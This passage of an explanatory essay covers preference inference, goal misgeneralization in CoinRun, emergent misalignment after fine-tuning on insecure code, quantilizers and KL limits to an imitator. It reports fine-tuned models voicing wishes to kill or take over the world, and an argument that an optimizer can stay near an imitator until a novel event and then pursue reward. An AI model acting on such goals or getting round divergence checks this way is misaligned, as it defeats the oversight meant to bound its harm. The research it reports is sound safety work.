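The 70/30 split could also arise if the person took the long branch on their first 30 walks, then discovered the short one and used it for the next 70. A model that assumes a fixed policy ignores the order of the walks and treats this person as still choosing at random.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated this kind of mismatch on a small grid with 25 possible rewards, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When the demonstrator was still learning and the model assumed a fixed policy, the probability it gave to the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Inference was worst for the earliest demonstrations and improved as the demonstrator's behavior stabilized. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

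A learner's choices can also reveal more than an expert's. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who presses one button, gets a banana and switches to the other reveals a preference for apples. In most of Giles and Chan's tests, a model that allowed for learning did well even when the details of the modeled learning process were wrong.

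*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also infers rewards from people who are still learning, but under weaker assumptions. Earlier work on assisting a learner assumed that the person was noisily optimal or always chose what looked best so far. These methods help designers separate early exploration from settled preference, but they still depend on assumptions about how people learn.

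### How wrong the choice model can be

Designers may not need a perfect choice model if a roughly correct one leads to a roughly correct reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model are harmless, given unlimited data. The Boltzmann model leads to a reward with the correct optimal policies even if the person's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as the person gives every action some probability and takes the best action most often in every state. If the model assumes perfect optimality, no misspecification is harmless.

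At the fork, the condition about the best action determines whether optimizing helps. Suppose one branch is better than the other by 10. If the person takes the better branch 70% of the time, a clone loses 3 per walk on average and an optimizer loses nothing. If the person takes the worse branch 70% of the time, perhaps out of habit, the clone loses 7 on average and the optimizer loses 10. The optimizer always takes the branch the person takes more often, so it removes an error the person makes less than half the time but repeats a more common one on every walk.

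The Boltzmann model also tolerates a wrong value of $\beta$, at least with unlimited data. With few demonstrations, the direction of the error matters. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did best in gridworld tests when the assumed $\beta$ was slightly too low, meaning that the demonstrator was treated as slightly less rational than they were. This is probably because assuming a high $\beta$ gives each mistake too much weight. If two actions differ in value by 1, the chance of picking the worse one is about 5% at $\beta=3$ but only about 1 in 22,000 at $\beta=10$, so at $\beta=10$ a single mistake would be strong evidence for a different reward.

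None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition model. Suppose the designers assume a discount factor of 0.9, and the fitted reward gives 90 for reaching a park bench and −100 for leaving it on the next step. Under their assumption, the two cancel, since $90-0.9\times100=0$, so the recordings can't rule this reward out. If the person's real discount factor is 0.95, the same visit to the bench is worth $90-0.95\times100=-5$. If both amounts were 100 times larger, it would be worth −500. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find this sensitivity surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They add that even a small error in the discount factor or the transition model doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward.

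Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found a bad worst case with continuous actions. A model of a person's choices can be almost right in every state and under every reward, yet lead to a squared error in the reward's parameters that is more than half the largest possible. Their proof changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the recordings. For example, making one exact steering angle far more likely hardly changes the overall distribution, because that angle is such a tiny part of the available range, but it greatly changes how well each reward explains the data.

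Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this, and they prove a milder bound for smoother cases. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's true behavior and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed choice model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

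The right-hand side averages the KL divergence between the person and the model over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. The bound on the expected squared error is proportional to the average divergence. If $c=0.5$ and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2.

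Hong and colleagues also show that a small error in the discount factor can cause only a small divergence. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine the reward parameters uniquely, which rules out hidden rewards like the bonus at the bench.

To test the bound with people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the recordings to represent human behavior, then tried to infer where the pad was. They started with a choice model that assumed near-optimal play and mixed in increasing amounts of the clone. As the choice model came closer to human behavior, the error in the pad's inferred position fell, and the researchers saw no sign that a small modeling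 error caused a large reward error.

This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers knew its true value. The bound depends on how the person would behave under the true reward, which designers normally don't know. The anti-rational model fits the walk to the kiosk perfectly with $-R$, but under the true reward $R$ it predicts that the person will avoid the kiosk, so its divergence is very large. Designers can't detect this from the walk alone. Hong and colleagues show that a better choice model usually leads to a better reward, but designers still need another way to tell which choice model is better.

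### Mistakes in chess

Chess avoids most of these problems, because both players normally want to win and a strong engine can identify most of their mistakes. In 2020, McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson introduced Maia, a neural network trained on millions of online games to predict the moves of players at a chosen skill level. It picks a move without searching ahead. Maia predicts human moves more accurately than engines built to win, partly because it reproduces many human errors that an engine searching ahead for a win would avoid.

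Maia avoids some human errors if it always plays the most probable move. It then plays the right move every time in a position where 60% of players find it, but it also always falls into a trap that catches 60% of players. Search can avoid that trap no matter how many people fall into it, because it works from the rules and the goal of winning instead of from people's choices. IRL aims for the same kind of correction, but it has to infer the goal, while a chess engine is given one.

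Whether human errors are a defect depends on what the user wants. A player who wants a realistic practice opponent needs them, but finding the best move requires search. Even in chess, the goal isn't always to win. A parent may play a weak move on purpose to keep a child interested, and an engine would count it as a mistake.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

In the park, the same 30% could call for opposite responses:

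| Why the person took the long branch | Effect of always taking the short branch |
|---|---|
| They weren't paying attention. | It saves them time. |
| They hadn't discovered the short branch yet. | It does what they would do now. |
| The short branch was icy. | It removes a precaution. |
| They enjoy some variety. | It removes something they like. |

Designers can settle some of these cases by recording the weather and the order of the walks, or by asking the person. Other cases involve disagreement about what is rational, as in the Allais paradox. In one version, people choose between a certain \$1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Many of those same people then choose a 10% chance of \$5 million over an 11% chance of \$1 million.

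No way of valuing the prizes makes both choices maximize expected utility. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the first choice implies that 11% of the value of \$1 million is more than 10% of the value of \$5 million, and the second implies the reverse. A machine that assumes people maximize expected utility must treat at least one of the choices as a mistake. Some people would welcome the correction, but others would say that certainty is worth something in itself and that the machine had overruled a sensible preference.

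Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to this paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite evidence that judgments about rationality differ between cultures, and that the order of survey questions can change how people describe their values. Asking the person is therefore useful but not always decisive, since the answer may depend on how the designers ask.

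Christiano doubts that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing is something like reproductive success, which no one wants a robot to pursue on their behalf. He thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it.

The case for correcting Alice is much stronger, because she would probably agree that she wanted to finish the paper. Even so, an assistant could remind her about it on day six instead of rearranging her week. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly suggested protecting the person's ability to choose in unclear cases, even if this satisfies fewer of their preferences.

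To follow that rule, we need to tell help from interference. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that a machine overrides a person's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their choices serve their own reward very badly. By that standard, an assistant that offered Alice a film every morning would be overriding her preferences if she cared about the paper, but not if she would rather watch films. We would therefore have to know whether her delay was a mistake before we could apply the test.

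## Which kind of failure does more harm

An assistant that wrongly infers that Alice doesn't care about her paper could act on that mistake efficiently, clearing her calendar and canceling her library books before she notices. A clone trained without examples of procrastination might only send her a few pointless messages. If these failures are typical, a clone could fail much more often than a machine that pursues an inferred goal and still do less harm overall. That depends on how much more harm a machine does when it competently pursues the wrong goal, and on whether a clone's failures really are incompetent.

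### Losing the skill or losing the goal

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can lose its capability and get stuck or act at random. It can also stay capable but pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous, because a capable agent can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one causes harm only by accident.

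Suppose some serious damage takes ten particular actions in a row, and the machine has five actions to choose from at each step. A machine that acts at random would do this damage about once in 10 million attempts ($5^{10}$). A planner whose reward happened to favor the damage would do it nearly every time. But random actions can easily cause damage that takes only one or two wrong moves.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a test to tell the two failures apart. They average the probability of a policy's sequence of states and actions, $\tau$, over many possible goals to get $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and over many policies that aren't optimizing anything to get $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. On a small grid, one policy kept going to the place where its target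 used to be, and the test put the probability that it was pursuing a goal above 99.9%. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes too large for complex environments, so the park's managers would have to judge by eye.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The training levels varied a lot, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

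An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin may be in its way. In a replication in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. That small advantage may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

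Langosco and colleagues also tried levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, so its goal was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, with or without a coin there.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents could handle a coin placed anywhere if its position in training varied over the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents needed more variety in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, which trained them to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They kept relying on the cheese's location until the area where it could appear in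 training was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues trained these agents without demonstrations, by reinforcement learning on the correct reward, so IRL didn't cause the mistake. The problem is similar to reward ambiguity, though, because getting the coin and moving right earned the same points in every training level. A frozen reward-derived policy can therefore go wrong in two ways. Its designers may infer the wrong reward, and the policy may then learn to pursue something other than that reward. A planner avoids the second risk because it calculates with the reward itself. A clone still faces that risk, since recordings of a skilled player on those levels would fit a habit of moving right just as well as an interest in coins.

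The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin agent to explain how a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a larger experiment to test how consistent such unintended goals are. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and color in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained 96 of them again with a different goal object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some objects had colors or shapes that were new to every agent, and the training reward didn't determine which object in a pair an agent should prefer.

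Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed the agent chose between objects by a Boltzmann-type formula. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when they were no longer rewarded. Testing only for the latest training goal could therefore miss an older one.

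Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it is hard to guess which feature an agent will pursue, although Brown and Young's method predicts this fairly accurately from the agent's training history in their own simple environment.

### A break-even calculation

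Let an *excursion* be any occasion when the robot leaves the demonstrated states. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a clone fails in 40% of its excursions and does 1 unit of harm each time, while a reward-derived policy fails in only 2%. If each of the reward-derived policy's failures does $h$ units of harm, the two do equal harm when

$$0.40\times 1 = 0.02\times h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h=20.$$

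The reward-derived policy is worse only if its failures do more than 20 times as much harm as the clone's. This break-even ratio is the clone's failure rate divided by the reward-derived policy's. If corrections from the demonstrator reduced the clone's failure rate to 10%, the ratio would fall to 5.

The real harm ratio depends partly on how much the machine can do. A delivery robot can damage a lawn by pursuing a wrong goal or by driving in circles, so its ratio may be well below 20. If the robot could also lock the gates and send messages to the park's staff, a planner with a wrong goal could use these abilities to pursue it, while random commands to the same systems would mostly achieve nothing.

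The ratio also depends on whether people can undo the damage. If a clone drives in circles on grass, the grass grows back, but a planner that clears an old tree for a shortcut does damage that people can't undo. If both machines end up in the pond, one robot is lost in either case and the ratio is 1.

How soon people notice a failure can matter more than how often either policy fails. Suppose each robot has 10 excursions a day. The clone would fail about 4 times a day, but a robot spinning on the grass is easy to spot, so the staff switch it off after its first failure. The reward-derived policy fails only about once every five days. Because it delivers its parcels on time, nobody connects it with the trampled flowers for 30 days, and by then it has failed about 6 times. If each of those failures does even a fifth as much harm as the clone's one failure, the reward-derived policy has done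 more harm in total.

In some tasks, flailing is itself dangerous. Suppose a random swerve on a highway kills someone one time in ten and otherwise does no harm. A competent failure that killed one person every time would be only 10 times as harmful, so at the failure rates above, the reward-derived policy would still be safer. The two policies would do equal harm if each competent failure killed two people. A surgical robot poses a similar problem if a patient starts to bleed unexpectedly while the blade is inside them, because one careless movement could be fatal. Stopping isn't a safe default in either case, since other cars may hit a stationary one and the patient would go on bleeding.

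### Clones that fail coherently

The calculation assumes that a clone fails only through incompetence. The block-pushing robots that drove the same arc wherever they started were a partial exception, because their failures had a pattern. Language models provide a more worrying exception. Developers often train these models further on example answers in a narrow subject, a form of behavioral cloning called *supervised fine-tuning*.

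In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although none of the training examples did. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that 20% of the answers were misaligned on 8 questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

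The reason for the flawed code also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which most of the misalignment disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model infers from its examples what kind of author would write them, then behaves like that author on other subjects too.

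Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured coherent and incoherent failures separately. They fine-tuned four models with publicly available weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Another model graded their answers to open-ended questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, misaligned answers were more common than incoherent ones, so the cloned policies usually failed coherently in these tests. Across the combinations, 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned and 4% to 18% were incoherent.

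Some models are less easily affected. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open-weight models they tested became misaligned in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote "end the friendship." After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

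The misalignment also appeared late in training. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. Stopping early would therefore have prevented most of the damage while losing little of the coding task. Developers can do this only if they test the model on subjects that aren't in its training data.

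Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies directions in one model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and seem to represent a kind of character. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found that models behaved worse on questions the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior. If they are right, a clone's coherent failures should become less common farther from its examples.

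### Does this apply to copies of people?

An AI model wrote all of the harmful advice that Vetter and colleagues used in training. They know of no case where fine-tuning on human data has caused emergent misalignment, so they tried to cause it with human writing. They searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the internal features behind the misalignment, and found many pages about villains, domination and manipulation. They selected 1,000 pages, had a model remove web clutter without changing the content or tone, and paired each page with a suitable question. For comparison, they had a model write new questions and answers on the same themes.

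| Model and training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, human text | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, AI-written text | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, human text | 2.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AI-written text | 6.3% | 16.3% |

All four rows use the same number of examples and the same learning rate. The models trained on human text mostly failed incoherently, as the simple picture of clones predicts. But a blog post about a villain is an odd answer to a user's question, and this mismatch may have caused the incoherence. Vetter and colleagues didn't test answers people wrote specifically for the questions, so they can't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the AI-written style made the difference.

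Most of these experiments also used models already trained to be helpful and harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment tended to worsen more, which may mean that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. A system trained only to imitate people wouldn't have this training to lose, so the experiments don't refute Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator of humans would be safe. They do show that copying a narrow set of actions can produce coherent, harmful behavior that no one demonstrated. Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment, so replacing cloning with an inferred reward wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

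The experiments also graded answers to questions, and a model that writes about taking over the world may not be able or inclined to carry out such a plan. The measured misalignment rate is uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that it shifts substantially when different judges grade the same answers, and that it doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability.

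Even a few coherent failures would change the break-even calculation. Suppose that 5% of the clone's failures are competent and do as much harm, $h$, as those of the reward-derived policy. The clone's expected harm per excursion is then

$$0.40\times(0.95\times 1+0.05\times h)=0.38+0.02h,$$

compared with $0.02h$ for the reward-derived policy. The clone is worse however large $h$ is.

| Share of the clone's failures that are competent | Break-even harm ratio |
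|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 1% | 25 |
| 4% | 96 |
| 5% | none, because the clone always does more harm |

A cloned policy that fails in 40% of its excursions outside the demonstrated states can be the safer choice only if fewer than 1 in 20 of those failures are competent, meaning that the policy skillfully pursues the wrong goal.

### Optimizing a policy only slightly

Designers can also use a learned policy as a baseline and improve on it a little. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a machine that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works as follows:

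1. It starts with a baseline policy that people consider fairly safe, such as an imitation of a person.
2. It ranks the baseline's possible actions by a score, which may leave out things that people care about.
3. It picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of the baseline's actions, in proportion to their probabilities under the baseline.

With $q=1$ the quantilizer simply follows the baseline, and as $q$ approaches zero it increasingly picks whichever of the baseline's actions has the highest score. Let $p(a)$ be the baseline's probability of action $a$, and let $c(a)\ge0$ be a cost that the score may have left out. The quantilizer's probability for any action, $Q_q(a)$, is at most $p(a)/q$, so

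$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the baseline's. This holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is. A chatbot that writes 100 drafts and sends the highest-scoring one has a similar limit, because it is at most 100 times as likely to send any particular answer as it is to write that answer in a single draft.

With $q=0.01$, however, the quantilizer can regularly make a mistake that the person rarely makes, even when the baseline copies the person perfectly. Suppose the person checks for children at a blind bend on 99% of walks, and the other 1% are the fastest. If the score measures only speed, the quantilizer will never check.

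The quantilizer can also make the clone's own errors up to 100 times as likely. Suppose that the person would never drive into the pond, but that the clone, in an unfamiliar spot beside the pond, assigns this a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the score wrongly ranks the route through the pond as the best, the quantilizer takes it about 1 time in 100. If the clone's probability were 1 in 100, the quantilizer would take that route every time. If the baseline were the person's true policy, the probability would stay at zero. The bound on harm is therefore only as good as the clone's estimates of very small probabilities, which are hard to check because the designers would need thousands of observations in the same unfamiliar state.

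Applying the quantilizer to each step separately compounds the risk. If an accident requires three rare actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the baseline causes it once in a billion attempts. The quantilizer can raise the probability of each action to 1 in 10, so the accident could happen once in 1,000 attempts. Ranking whole plans avoids this compounding, but the designers need a baseline that can propose good plans.

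A reward-derived policy is a riskier baseline if its goal is wrong, because the harmful action may already be common. When a dog pushes the robot to the far side of the flower bed, the best policy for the time-only reward always drives across. A quantilizer with that baseline must also drive across, even if its score penalizes trampling flowers. If the baseline follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$, it still crosses about 98% of the time, because crossing is 4 steps quicker. The bound allows up to 100 times the baseline's expected harm, which is already close to the maximum, so the bound guarantees nothing.

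### Staying close to an imitator

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from a model trained by imitation. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the imitator $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ diverges from its baseline by $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits in a single decision. A divergence limit of 20 bits would let the new policy always take an action that the imitator takes with a probability of about one in a million.

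Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the person. Suppose again that the person would never drive into the pond and the imitator gives this a tiny probability. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Training the imitator limits only the *person's* divergence from the imitator, which is a weaker condition because it gives no weight to actions the person never takes.

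Their main theorem describes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each program that imitates the person, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until some event that has never happened before, and then acts to maximize reward. Both programs fit the recordings equally well. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one. The longer programs resemble the treacherous models that worried the critic of Cohen's earlier imitator.

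The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the reward-seeking plan once the event happens. A strong optimizer can wait for the event and follow that plan from then on, with a total divergence of no more than about $\Delta$ bits. If the reward and the event are simple to describe, $\Delta$ is small no matter how long the optimizer runs or how cautious the person was.

More recordings help little. The optimizer waits for an event that the recordings don't contain, so with more recordings it has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

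The theorem applies to an ideal imitator and a very capable optimizer, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They also used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a language model while keeping it close to its original predictions. The original model gave simple behaviors enough probability that the fine-tuned model could adopt them and still stay close to it. Cohen and colleagues call the results bad but not catastrophic.

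Cohen and colleagues suggest using the imitator that asks for help as the baseline instead. If any plausible model of the person gives an action zero probability, this imitator never takes the action on its own. A policy that gave the action any probability would then diverge infinitely from the baseline, so even a loose limit on divergence would forbid it. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The exact method would take too much computation to run, and they don't yet have the tools to test an approximation.
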